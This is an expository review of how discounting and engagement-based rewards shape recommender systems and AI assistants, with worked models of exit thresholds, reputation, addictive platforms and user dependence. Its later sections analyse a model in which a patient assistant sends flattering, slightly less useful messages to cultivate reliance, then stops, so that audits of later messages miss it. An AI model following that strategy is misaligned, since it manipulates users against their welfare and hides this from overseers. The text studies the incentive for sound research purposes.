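# Short-term engagement incentives and long-term user welfare in repeated decision problems

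## Discounting, engagement and dependence in repeated choices

Recommender systems and AI assistants serve the same people repeatedly. The companies that run them mostly train and judge them by quick measures such as clicks, minutes of use, ratings and return visits. Observing how users' lives go over the following months and years is slow and expensive. Research on this gap treats it as a repeated decision problem, in which each of the system's choices also changes the user before the next one.

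A student who uses a chatbot for mathematics homework on most school nights presents it with a repeated choice. When the student gets stuck on an equation, the chatbot can give the answer, which ends the evening early and usually pleases the student, or it can help the student learn to find the answer, which takes longer and irritates some students but may leave them able to solve the next equation alone. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested roughly this choice in high-school classes, using a plain GPT-4 chat and a tutor version with safeguards. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that the plain chat in that study raised performance in practice sessions by 48 per cent but lowered performance on a later unaided exam by 17 per cent, compared with students who had no AI. The tutor version mostly avoided that loss,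 which *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) interprets as an absence of harm, not as evidence of a gain in unaided skill.

### The homework problem as a Markov decision process

The usual formal description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, which has four parts. The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. In this example, it consists of what the student can already do alone, how close the exam is, and how much the student relies on the assistant. The actions are what the assistant can do tonight, which is either give the answer or teach. The reward is a number received after the action, perhaps based on a thumbs-up. The transitions are the rules, usually probabilistic, that determine tomorrow's state from tonight's state and action. "Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that still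 affects the future, so last month's lesson can matter tonight only through what the student now knows.

In practice the assistant observes only messages, not most of this state. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of extended conversations with language models, therefore models the user's goals and progress as a hidden state and evaluates a reply partly by its effect on later turns.

The transitions make the problem hard, because tonight's answer changes what the student can do tomorrow. If the student arrived in the same condition every night, whatever the assistant had done before, the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) would collect the largest reward available each night, regardless of how much weight was put on the future. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, describes online advertising in this simpler form, known as a contextual bandit. The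 system picks an ad to suit the page, the user clicks or doesn't, and the next page view starts afresh.

### The discounted sum and the horizon

A decision-maker who faces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on needs some way to add them up. The standard way multiplies each one by a power of a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is the weight on a reward one round later, relative to the same reward now. At γ = 0, the decision-maker is myopic and counts only the current round. If every reward equals 1, the discounted sum is S = 1 + γ + γ² + ⋯. The terms after the first add up to γS, so S = 1 + γS, which gives S = 1/(1−γ). This is the horizon, roughly how many rounds ahead the decision-maker takes into account.

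| γ | Horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Weight on a reward 10 rounds later | Share of all weight that lies beyond the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 rounds | 0.001 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 10 rounds | 0.35 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 100 rounds | 0.90 | 37% |

With homework on five nights a week, γ = 0.9 gives a horizon of about two weeks and γ = 0.99 gives one of about twenty weeks. The table includes the last column because rewards beyond the horizon still carry some weight. The horizon in actual time also depends on the length of a round. In Murphy's example, a system acts every tenth of a second, so γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of two seconds.

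Now put some invented ratings on the two actions. Giving the answer earns 8 out of 10. Teaching earns only 6, but a student who has had one such lesson rates the assistant half a point higher on every later night. Teaching tonight therefore costs c = 2 now and returns g = 0.5 per night from tomorrow on, and the discounted value of those returns is gγ/(1−γ). The two sides balance where c(1−γ) = gγ, that is, at

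γ* = c/(c + g) = 2/2.5 = 0.8.

This is a patience threshold, the discount factor at which the better action changes. At γ = 0.5 the later half-points are worth 0.5 in total, so the assistant does better by giving the answer. They are worth 4.5 at γ = 0.9 and 49.5 at γ = 0.99, so teaching is much better at both values.

The formula for the threshold is the same whatever the reason for the later half-points. The student may rate the assistant higher because the lessons work. Alternatively, an action could lose two points tonight and earn them back later because the student has stopped checking and now accepts whatever the assistant produces. The student's prospects differ between the two cases. An action that gives up some reward now to raise the user's later reliance is called cultivation, and *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) builds a model on the choice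 between answering and cultivating.

There can also be more than one threshold, so greater patience doesn't always push behaviour in one direction, even in a problem with three nonzero rewards. In an example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one branch gives an immediate reward of 10, while the other gives rewards of 0, 50 and −50 in successive steps. The second branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ lies between about 0.28 and 0.72. A very impatient agent rejects it because the 50 comes too late, and a very patient one rejects it because of the loss that follows.

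### Whose patience, and success by when

Arguments about short-termism often slide between four different quantities, each of which someone might call "the horizon".

*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) separates two interpretations of the discount factor γ. It can represent the time value of rewards, equivalent to an interest rate of (1−γ)/γ per round, or a probability of 1−γ that the process stops in each round. As an interest rate, γ = 0.9 per school night means 11 per cent a night, far more than a solvent company would pay. A firm that discounts money at 10 per cent a year has a nightly discount factor of about 0.9997 and a horizon of some 3,800 nights. If 2 per cent of students also quit each night, the combined discount factor is about 0.98, and the horizon drops to 50 nights. The firm's effective horizon for a given user therefore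 depends mostly on how long that user is likely to stay. A constant γ can safely account for users leaving only if their decision to leave doesn't depend on what the system does, but a student who gets three wrong answers in a row may well leave because of them.

The discount factor used in training, γ, is separate from the firm's own. Engineers choose it, or they choose the length of an episode, after which the process resets and nothing further counts. Murphy treats a conversation with a chatbot as one episode. If the episode's length is known, γ can equal 1, so that every reply counts fully, but training would still give no weight to the student's exam in June. Many language models have been trained with a much shorter horizon than one conversation. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers typically train them on rewards for the next turn alone. Its own method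 scores a reply by simulating the rest of the collaboration, which extends the horizon to many turns, but far short of a school year. A firm that plans ten years ahead can release a model trained with a horizon of one reply. It can also apply a longer horizon after training, by comparing several finished models and keeping the one whose users are still active after three months.

The student's own discount factor also matters. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) describe human preferences as often biased toward immediate satisfaction, and argue that training on in-the-moment ratings passes the bias on. They don't quantify the bias, but the weight a student gives to a later result depends heavily on it. For an exam twenty school nights away, a student with γ = 0.99 per night puts a weight of 0.82 on the result, one with γ = 0.9 puts 0.12, and one with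 γ = 0.5 puts about a millionth. A student may also plan on Sunday to learn the method, then want the answer on Tuesday night. Some models represent this conflict as two selves in one user.

Last comes the period over which anyone measures success. In the randomised trial in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), students with earlier access to AI support scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On the midterm that followed, which they sat without AI, they averaged 70.0 against 71.5 for the others, a difference well within chance. Someone who stopped measuring at the homework would have reported a success. A later test date need not wipe out a gain, however. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave a random half or so of 211 undergraduates access to AI while they studied an unfamiliar topic for up to 35 minutes. Those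 students scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. The students who mainly had the AI write for them handed in better essays on the day and showed no such advantage in the unaided essays a week on. (They were only 9 per cent of the AI users, and they chose that way of working themselves, so this last comparison is suggestive at best.)

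### Engagement, retention, approval and welfare

The reward signal is the measured quantity that training or selection pushes upward. In the homework case, there are several candidates. Engagement is observed use, such as messages, minutes or sessions. Retention is whether the student still comes back after weeks or months. Approval is what the student expresses about a reply, by giving it a thumbs-up or preferring it to another. Welfare is how well off the student is over time. Nobody can observe all of it, so every model and experiment uses a narrower measure instead. For the homework example, we use what the student can solve unaided at the end of the school year.

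Message counts, ratings and retention can all diverge from how much a student learns. Teaching a student to solve a problem may take a dozen messages, while giving the answer takes one. A system rewarded for messages might therefore teach, or it might just prolong the conversation, while a system rewarded for ratings gives the answer. A student may stop using the system after mastering algebra or after failing the exam, and both count as lost retention even though the first is a success.

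Recommender systems that learn by reinforcement mostly use engagement as the reward, according to Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. That choice assumes that behaviour reveals what people want. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) disputes this assumption, arguing that clicks and views, especially in fast feeds, over-represent quick reactions relative to considered ones. Retention seems a better proxy, since people have had time to think again before they return. The Netflix study *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) says that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare. But it also notes that the same viewing choices can have different causes, with different implications for welfare, and it makes no precise welfare claim.

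Approval is also an imperfect measure, because people can be wrong about what has helped them, and a positive rating looks the same whether they are right or wrong. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that students' sense of how much they had learned in the Bastani trial did not match their performance. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, by contrast, 88 per cent of the students with access to the AI called it helpful, and on average it was.

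Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define well-being as the extent to which an interaction supports a person's longer-run functioning and life outcomes, and list possible measures, such as reduced regret or sustained progress toward a goal. They add that platforms rarely learn whether a conversation later helped with the problem that prompted it. If an assistant never receives a student's exam results, its maker can't use the student's welfare as a reward signal, even if it wants to.

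### Reliance and dependence

Reliance, written ε, is the share of a person's decisions that follow the system's output. If the student uses the assistant's method on eight exercises out of ten, ε = 0.8. Oberman gives the everyday example of driving directions, which are usually right, so the driver stops checking them. A year later, the driver follows the route turn by turn and could not work it out alone.

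Heavy reliance on a tool is not a problem in itself. A walker with a good map should follow it nearly all the time, and an engineer should use a calculator for long division. Reliance serves people when the tool is right more often than they would be, when they can count on having it, and when they have no other use for the skill it replaces. The homework student does not meet the last condition, because mathematics homework is meant to build the skill, and students generally can't use a chatbot in exams. Professionals can also fail to meet it, though less visibly. Denton and colleagues observe that heavy AI use may erode the expertise people need to check the AI's work.

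What a person wants from a tool also varies with the task. Anderson and colleagues distinguish a concierge, who does the task, from a collaborator, who thinks along with the user, and a coach, who pushes back. The same student might reasonably want a concierge for formatting a bibliography and a coach for algebra. Some influence on the user is also welcome. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the user may be the main purpose of an educational assistant.

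Dependence is reliance or use that persists or grows although it does not serve the user, or that leaves the user less able to do without the system. Either can happen without the other. After a year of using a navigation app, a driver may be unable to find the way without it but still be better off because the trips were shorter. A student who opens a learning app every night out of habit, learning nothing and not enjoying it much, may have lost no ability. Evidence that people would struggle without a tool therefore does not show whether the tool has harmed them. Showing that requires a measure of welfare and a comparison with people who never had the tool.

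### The question and five answers to it

This section is about when a system, or the firm behind it, earns more by making its users dependent than by serving them well, and whether the answer changes as it gives more weight to the future. The worked threshold shows that intuition is a poor guide here. The patience that makes a lesson worthwhile despite a loss tonight can also make it worthwhile to cultivate dependence. Whether it does depends on what the later rewards are for and who can leave.

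Some argue that a system that looks far enough ahead will avoid harming users, because users who are harmed eventually stop using it. Others argue that looking ahead gives a system a reason to make users dependent, because the reward for doing so comes later. A third view is that the reward signal is at fault, and that a system that maximises the wrong quantity will go wrong over short and long horizons alike. A more optimistic view is that users can judge for themselves and steer the system by choosing what they ask for, changing how they use it, or leaving. Others hold that users can lose skills without any bad incentive, because abilities fade with disuse even when the assistant is honest, helpful and has nothing to gain.

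## The view that patience protects users

One explanation of the harm is that firms are short-sighted. A homework assistant that fills its answers with advertisements, or stretches a ten-minute problem to half an hour, earns a little more that night but annoys students, some of whom never come back. A firm that counts revenue over the next two years, rather than only that night's, has a reason to keep students happy even if nobody there cares about them. On this view, mistreating users would stop being profitable if firms trained systems on later outcomes and judged managers by the next year's user numbers.

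### The exit threshold

Suppose a firm earns v from a user in every round in which it serves them well. In any round it can instead exploit the user, which brings in a one-off extra g but drives the user away for good with probability p. A well-served user is worth V = v/(1−γ), counting the current round, so the later rounds are worth γV today. Exploiting the user once gains g and loses pγV on average. Serving well pays when

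g ≤ pγv/(1−γ), which rearranges to γ ≥ g/(g + pv).

The same threshold applies to a firm that plans to exploit the user in every round until the user leaves. Its payoff is (v + g)/(1 − γ(1−p)), which is less than v/(1−γ) when γ is above that threshold.

For example, if v = 1, g = 0.5 and p = 0.1 (invented numbers), the threshold is 0.5/0.6 = 0.833, which corresponds to a horizon of six rounds. At γ = 0.8 the later rounds are worth 4, so a one-in-ten chance of losing them is an expected loss of 0.4. That is less than the 0.5 gained by exploiting the user, so the firm does better by exploiting. At γ = 0.9 the later rounds are worth 9 and the expected loss rises to 0.9, so the firm does better by not exploiting the user.

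A horizon of six school nights requires little foresight from a company, but the threshold horizon, 1 + g/(pv), grows quickly as departures become less likely.

| Chance that exploitation drives the user away (p) | Patience threshold | Horizon at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 1.5 rounds |
| 0.1 | 0.833 | 6 rounds |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 51 rounds |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 501 rounds |

The homework firm, with a horizon of about 3,800 nights, meets the threshold in every row of the table. When ordinary student turnover cuts that horizon to 50 nights, the firm falls just short of the threshold in the third row. The probability p covers only departures caused by exploitation, so a firm whose users are leaving anyway has less reason to treat them well. Anything that makes leaving harder, including dependence, lowers p. Estimating p requires long-run experiments of the kind some companies have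 run, because the theory does not give its value.

### Reputation for quality

Economists worked out the case p = 1 for ordinary goods around 1980. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would make a seller deliver the quality it promised if no court could enforce the promise. Their example was the taste of a hamburger, which a court would struggle to judge. They assumed that managers want only wealth and place no value on honesty, and that customers immediately tell one another everything, so a seller that cheats once loses all its later sales of high-quality goods.

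Even that punishment fails under perfect competition, where the price equals the cost of production. An honest seller then makes no profit on future sales, so losing them does no harm. In the formula above, v = 0 puts the threshold at 1, and no firm is that patient. Sellers stay honest only if the price exceeds the costs they could recover by quitting, and by enough that the discounted future margins outweigh the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler call this margin "protection money" that customers pay. The condition is hard to meet for an AI assistant that loses money on every free conversation, because its maker then has only the hope of later profits to protect.

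Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, calculated how large the margin must be. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published it in 1983 as *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*. A seller can "milk" its reputation by selling the cheapest permitted version at the price of the good one for a single period and then leaving the market. Milking doesn't pay if the margin v is at least i times the cost saving g, where i is the interest rate per period. If the good version costs $8 to make, the worst permitted version costs $5, and i is 10 per cent, the price must be at least $8.30. Since i = (1−γ)/γ, this condition is the exit threshold with p = 1.

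The condition is much harder to meet when customers judge quality slowly or unreliably. If they detect the true quality only with probability p, Shapiro's required margin becomes (i/p)g, which is the general form of the exit threshold. If they detect it one time in ten, the $8 product has to sell for $11. A delay of n periods before customers learn the quality has roughly the same effect as multiplying the interest rate by n. The quality of advice is often slow to show, since a student may not find out until June whether the help in October was any good. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, concluded that reputation works imperfectly because it can reward good quality only after a lag. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, gives some reason for optimism. Even when customers can't judge a product accurately after using it, better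 firms end up with more customers because fewer of their customers leave dissatisfied.

A known end date is a harder problem, because in the last period a seller has no future sales to lose and so it cheats. Klein and Leffler point out that customers who know the date will expect this and pay only for the lowest quality. The period before that becomes the last one that matters, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier period, however large the margin. The argument fails if nobody can name a date by which the seller will be gone, and it requires customers who think ahead. If students instead react only to how the assistant has treated them, and all of them stop using it on a known date in June, a perfectly patient firm (γ = 1) with the numbers above would exploit them only on the last four nights.

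### Users who drift away and return

People sometimes neglect an app for a week and then open it again, which the exit threshold can't represent because it makes leaving final. Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement*, built a model that allows for this. Each time a user opens the app, the app chooses a piece of content, which yields some revenue and a good or bad experience. Content that earns more can give a worse experience. The state of the decision problem is the user's satisfaction x, the running total of these experiences.

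A demand function f(x) gives the probability that someone using the app now will use it again at the next step. This probability never falls as satisfaction, x, rises. For someone who is away, the probability is (1−φ)f(x), where φ (c in Calvano and colleagues' notation) is the friction of coming back. At φ = 0 returning is as easy as staying, and at φ = 1 anyone who leaves never returns. While a user is away, the app earns nothing from them and cannot change x. The app chooses content to maximise its discounted revenue.

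The difficulty is that the gaps between visits are random and depend on how the app has behaved. Calvano and colleagues remove it by counting visits instead of time steps. If the next visit comes w steps from now, its revenue carries a weight of γ to the power w. Averaged over the possible gaps, the weight is γf̃(x), where

f̃(x) = f(x) + (1−f(x)) · (1−φ)f(x)γ / [1 − γ(1 − (1−φ)f(x))].

The first term covers a user who returns at the next step. The second covers a user who skips at least one step, with a further factor of γ for each step missed. The app now faces the same problem as if it served a captive user, except that its discount factor varies with the user's satisfaction. An app with dissatisfied users is in effect less patient. If every visit earns 1 and satisfaction stays constant, a user is worth 1/(1−γf̃(x)).

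One of their examples has γ = 0.9 and three levels of satisfaction. A user whose satisfaction is below 0 stops using the app. A user between 0 and an upper threshold has a 60 per cent chance of continuing, and one at or above the threshold has a 99 per cent chance. Each unit of satisfaction costs the app one unit of revenue. When the upper threshold is 4 and a new user starts at 0, the app has three plans worth considering.

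| What the app does | Payoff with no friction | Payoff with full friction |
|---|---|---|
| Takes all the revenue it can at once and loses the user | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Keeps the user at the 60 per cent level | 6.40 | 2.17 |
| Gives up 4 at the start, then keeps the user at the 99 per cent level | 5.91 | 5.17 |

Without friction, users who leave soon return, so the app settles for the 60 per cent level. With full friction every departure is final, so the app offers better content to keep the user more satisfied, and it earns less than it would without friction (5.17 against 6.40). More friction can also increase use. Calvano and colleagues calculate at least 63.4 expected visits in the first 100 steps with more friction, and at most 60.4 with less. When they compare no friction with full friction, the order reverses after about 110 steps, because the user who faces full friction eventually leaves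 for good. With other demand levels, however, the increase in use can last for any chosen period.

They explain the result through modified demand elasticity, the proportional change in f̃ for a small change in satisfaction. Without friction, lifting the user from the 60 per cent level to the 99 per cent level raises f̃ by 7 per cent, from 0.938 to 0.999. With full friction, the same change raises f̃ by 65 per cent. Friction always increases this elasticity, which strengthens the reason to invest, but it also reduces what a user is worth, which weakens that reason. The elasticity effect is larger only when use is already high.

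The result is also sensitive to the upper threshold. If the threshold rises from 4 to 5 and nothing else changes, an app with no friction still keeps the user at the 60 per cent level. With full friction, the app now does best by taking 6 at once and letting the user leave, since keeping the user satisfied would earn only 4.17. The same obstacle to returning therefore improves the user's treatment when the threshold is 4 but worsens it when the threshold is 5.

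Patience has a steadier effect. In the frictionless example with the threshold at 4, an app that treats users better gives up 4 once and gets 0.39 extra visits per step from then on. By the rule for the homework lesson, this is worthwhile when γ exceeds 4/4.39 = 0.911, so an app only slightly more patient than the one in the table would treat users better even without friction. Calvano and colleagues also prove more generally that if an app can earn enough from a user, any policy that leaves satisfaction below a given level for more than a small share of visits is suboptimal for the app. The required amount is proportional to log(1/γ) and inversely proportional to the modified elasticity. With full friction the elasticity does not depend on γ, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the required amount about tenfold. With low friction the gain from patience is smaller, because a patient app can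 wait for people to come back. The result gives a sufficient condition with unspecified constants, so it cannot be used to certify any particular app.

This supports the patience view well as long as x measures something worth having, but formally x is whatever makes people come back. In another example from Calvano and colleagues' paper, x is a user's interest in Instagram. Moderate levels produce "healthy" use, on 60 per cent of days, and levels above a threshold produce addiction, with use on 90 per cent of days. At γ = 0.95, Instagram does slightly better by keeping the user healthy (12.4 against 12.1). But if its rivals become more addictive, so that a user who skips a day is only half as likely to open Instagram the next day, it earns more by getting the user addicted (10.7 against 9.4). The mathematics is the same as in the previous example, except that the high state is now called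 addiction. The patience view therefore needs the further premise that what keeps people coming back is what is good for them.

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, apply similar reasoning to AI services that answer questions directly, such as ChatGPT. For each question from a non-subscriber, the service chooses between an answer with advertisements, which earns money now, and one without, which earns nothing immediately but makes the user more likely to stay and eventually subscribe. The higher the discount factor, the more often the best policy leaves out advertisements. In simulations with 500 users over 20 periods, at a discount factor of 0.95, advertisement-heavy policies earned more early on but then shrank the user base, and switching later to answers without advertisements did not make up for the loss. Zhang and colleagues assume that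 advertisements drive people away, so the simulations illustrate the patience view but can't test it. In the main version of the model, subscribers never leave and never see advertisements, which leaves open how a firm would treat people once they pay.

### When rivals compete for attention

Competition makes a badly treated user more likely to leave, because the user has somewhere else to go. The resulting rise in p would by itself strengthen the case, but competition can also change v and g. Suppose a rival's arrival doubles p to 0.2 and halves what the firm earns from each user, to v = 0.5. The threshold stays at 0.833. If exploitation also captures time that the user would have spent with the rival, g might rise to 0.7, which would raise the threshold to 0.875.

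Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, examine this last possibility. In their model, each platform first chooses how addictive to make its service. A consumer sees these choices, decides which platforms to join, and divides limited attention among them. Platforms are free to use and earn revenue from attention. They call a service more addictive if it is worth less to join but each extra minute on it is worth more once the consumer has joined. Their examples include infinite scrolling and intrusive notifications. The consumer can be understood as a far-sighted self who decides whether to sign up and a short-sighted self who decides when to stop.

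A platform with rivals has an incentive to limit its addictiveness, because consumers can drop it and spend their time elsewhere if it isn't worth joining. But it also has an incentive to be more addictive, because a slightly more addictive service takes minutes from the others. Which incentive is stronger depends on how scarce attention is. The table uses Ichihashi and Kim's illustrative functions, in which a minutes on a service of addictiveness d are worth 1 − e^(−(a−d)) to the consumer and each unit of attention reduces the consumer's payoff by 0.5. The units are arbitrary.

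| Attention available | Number of platforms | Addictiveness | Consumer's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.151 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.070 | 0.112 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.307 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.163 | 0.072 |

A consumer who has only 0.6 units of attention gives all of it to a single platform even if the platform isn't addictive, so a monopolist gains nothing by making it addictive. Two platforms can still take attention from each other, and both raise addictiveness until the consumer is about to drop one of them. If the consumer has 1.0 units, a monopolist can gain more attention by raising addictiveness, and it does so until the service is barely worth joining. Competition then helps, because the consumer has an alternative. Adding platforms has much the same effect as reducing the attention available, and under a mild technical condition, a sufficiently crowded market always ends up more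 addictive than one in which the platforms act together.

The scarce-attention result depends on Ichihashi and Kim's assumption that the monopolist in the first row, which earns the same over a range of addictiveness levels, picks the level that is best for the consumer. Without that assumption, competition would help there too. The assumption becomes unnecessary if addictive features cost money to build, which seems realistic. If they cost enough, competition makes services more addictive however much attention people have, and the platforms would earn more if they all agreed to cap addictiveness.

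The addictive design is the most profitable one for these platforms, given what their rivals do. The game has no discount factor, so the incentive does not come from short-sightedness about money, and a longer horizon would not remove it by itself.

Zhang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about rivals, finding that a service should show fewer advertisements as the alternatives improve. The two results are compatible because the firms in the two models control different things. Advertisements make a service less attractive and don't keep users on it, whereas infinite scrolling can make a service less worth joining but harder to stop using. In another version of Ichihashi and Kim's model, the feature makes a service both more worth joining and more absorbing, and competition improves quality. Competition therefore protects users from mistreatment that drives them away, but it may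 encourage harmful features that keep them using a service.

### Charging a price and limiting use

If platforms earn their money from a fixed charge for access, as Netflix does, extra minutes of use bring in nothing. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, such platforms set addictiveness to zero. This improves the service, but the consumer may still be worse off after paying for it. A monopolist charges everything the service is worth to the consumer, leaving a net benefit of zero. In the example with 0.6 of attention, two platforms would each charge 0.067, leaving the consumer a net benefit of 0.084, which is less than the 0.112 from two free and mildly addictive platforms.

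The reason is the consumer's bargaining position. A consumer who drops one platform has more time for the other, and that time is worth more when the other is addictive, so each platform has to offer more to avoid being dropped. Ichihashi and Kim prove that free services leave the consumer better off whenever there are at least two platforms and total attention is fixed. A subscription can therefore fix the design problem and still cost users more than the fix is worth to them. The comparison assumes that the consumer correctly foresees, when joining, how much time the service will take.

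A limit on usage affects a service's design as well as the time people spend on it. If a regulator caps use at 0.693 for a consumer with 1.0 of attention, the amount the consumer would choose on a service with no addictive features, the monopolist can't increase use by making the service addictive. It therefore cuts addictiveness from 0.307 to zero, and the consumer's net benefit rises from zero to 0.153.

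With two platforms, a cap on total use helps less because they still compete for shares of the time it allows. When the consumer has plenty of time, both platforms in the example choose an addictiveness of 0.307, and the net benefit is zero. A total cap of 0.6 reduces addictiveness to 0.070 and raises the net benefit to 0.112. No total cap reduces addictiveness to zero, but a separate cap of 0.693 on each platform would, and it would raise the net benefit to 0.307.

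People could set such limits for themselves, but in the model they don't. One person's limit has too little effect to change how a platform designs its service, so anyone who sets one gives up minutes they would have enjoyed and still faces the same addictive product. Every consumer chooses the maximum, although all of them would be better off if they cut back together.

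## The view that patience makes dependence profitable

In the exit model, a patient firm treats users well because badly treated users leave. If users instead stay and come to rely more on the system, patience can give the firm a reason to increase that reliance. Oberman isolates this incentive in a model with one assistant, one user and no exit. An impatient assistant gives its best answer every time, while a patient one makes the user dependent.

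In the model, an assistant's messages can, over a year, increase the share of its advice that a person follows, even though the person can ignore any single message. This is a reason to doubt the old idea in AI safety that a system which can only talk is safe because people can always ignore it.

### How reliance grows and fades

In each round, the user acts as the assistant's message directs with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes according to

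ε(t+1) = (1−δ)ε(t) + η(1−ε(t)).

Here δ is the share of existing reliance that fades each round, and η is how strongly the message builds new reliance. The factor 1−ε(t) is the room left for reliance to grow, since a user can follow at most all of the advice. With η = 0.01 and no fading, a message raises reliance from 0.2 to 0.208, or from 0.8 to 0.802. If messages of the same strength arrive every round, reliance approaches η/(η+δ), which is 1 without fading and 0.17 if 5 per cent fades each round.

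Marketing researchers have used almost the same equation since 1957. *On optimal advertising policies and equilibria* (Viscolani, 2007) describes the Vidale–Wolfe model, in which a product's market share decays by itself while advertising wins over part of the remaining market. An advertiser spends money to get this growth, whereas Oberman's assistant gives up approval.

The assistant can send two kinds of message. An "answer" message is as helpful as possible, earns approval of q + αε, and builds no reliance (η = 0). A "cultivate" message earns approval of q − c + αε, which is lower by c, and builds reliance at strength η. Oberman describes cultivating messages as engaging, flattering and slightly less useful. For example, a homework assistant might end each solution by urging the student to check every later step with it. This would irritate some students a little and make the rest less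 inclined to try alone.

The term αε is the extra approval that reliance brings. Oberman reasons that a user who already defers to the assistant second-guesses it less, and so rates the same answer higher. Without this term, the assistant would have no reason to cultivate reliance.

### The threshold for cultivating

If the assistant always answers, reliance shrinks by a factor of 1−δ each round, so the extra approval is αε now, α(1−δ)ε next round, and so on. The discounted total is

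V(ε) = q/(1−γ) + αε/(1−γ(1−δ)).

Now suppose the assistant cultivates once and answers from then on. It loses c at once. From the next round, reliance is higher by η(1−ε), and V shows that each unit of reliance is worth α/(1−γ(1−δ)). The gain from the one message is therefore

−c + γαη(1−ε)/(1−γ(1−δ)).

The gain is largest when the user has no reliance yet, because the headroom is then greatest. Setting it to zero at ε = 0 gives c(1−γ(1−δ)) = γαη, and collecting the terms in γ gives the patience threshold:

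γ* = c/(αη + c(1−δ)).

Oberman proves that an assistant at or below this threshold does best by always answering, no matter how much the user currently relies on it. Without fading, the formula reduces to c/(c + αη), which is the threshold for the homework lesson with g = αη.

Oberman's slow-cultivation example has α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and δ = 0. One cultivating message then lowers the assistant's immediate reward by 0.1 and raises its reward by 0.01 in every later round. The threshold for γ is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909, which corresponds to a horizon of 11 rounds. In a faster example, with η = 0.1, the threshold falls to 0.5. In that example, an assistant with γ = 0.45 always answers, and one with γ = 0.55 cultivates twice, which brings reliance to 0.19.

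Setting the gain to zero at other levels of reliance gives the point at which cultivation stops paying:

ε̂ = 1 − c(1−γ(1−δ))/(αηγ).

Oberman reports a threshold of 0.909 for the slow example. The figures in the table come from putting the same values, with q = 1, into the formulas.

| γ | Reliance at which cultivation stops | Rounds of cultivation | Gain in discounted approval over always answering |
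|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Never starts | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.47 | 64 | 6% |
| 0.98 | 0.80 | 159 | 23% |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 229 | 40% |

If 2 per cent of a homework firm's students quit each night, its γ is about 0.98, and with these numbers it would cultivate for 159 school nights, most of a school year. The cultivating assistant's approval would stay below that of an always-answering assistant for the first 11 nights, and its running total would not overtake the other's until the 23rd, so a company that compared the two over 20 nights would keep the one that always answers.

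### Why cultivation comes first and then stops

Without fading, the best plan is to cultivate in consecutive rounds at the start and then answer forever. Oberman proves this by taking any plan that answers in one round and cultivates in the next, and swapping the two. The assistant then incurs c one round earlier, a loss of c(1−γ), but it also collects the extra approval one round earlier, a gain of γαη(1−ε). At γ = 0.95 and zero reliance, the loss is 0.005 and the gain is 0.0095. The gain exceeds the loss until reliance reaches ε̂, so an assistant that is going to cultivate should start in the first round.

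The assistant keeps sending messages as long as each one adds more in discounted approval than the 0.1 deducted for sending it. At γ = 0.95, the first message adds 0.19. Each message uses up 1 per cent of the remaining headroom, so the next adds 1 per cent less. The 64th adds 0.1009 and a 65th would add 0.0999, so the assistant stops after 64. Reliance does not fade, so it stays at 0.47. As γ approaches 1, so does the level of reliance at which the assistant stops.

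The assistant stops cultivating dependence without intervention, but only after the user has become reliant. An auditor who sampled its messages from after round 64 would find only its best answers.

### When reliance fades

Fading makes cultivation less worthwhile. If 5 per cent of reliance fades each round, the threshold is 0.1/0.105, or about 0.952, and the corresponding horizon nearly doubles to 21 rounds. If 10 per cent fades, the threshold is exactly 1, so cultivation never benefits an assistant that discounts at all. One message then adds 0.01 to approval in the next round, 0.009 in the one after, and so on. Even without discounting, these gains total 0.1, which only equals the message's cost. In general, a sufficiently patient assistant will cultivate only if the fading rate δ is below αη/c.

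The example is therefore very sensitive to δ, which the model takes as given. At δ = 0.1, plain answers halve a user's reliance in under seven rounds. It would not be worth making a student dependent if they returned to independent work that quickly.

Oberman proves less about what a patient assistant does once reliance fades. The threshold γ* holds for every δ, and answering is best whenever reliance is at or above ε̂, but the theorem does not determine the best choice below ε̂. Oberman computed the best plan for four sets of values, and in each case the assistant cultivates only up to some level b below ε̂.

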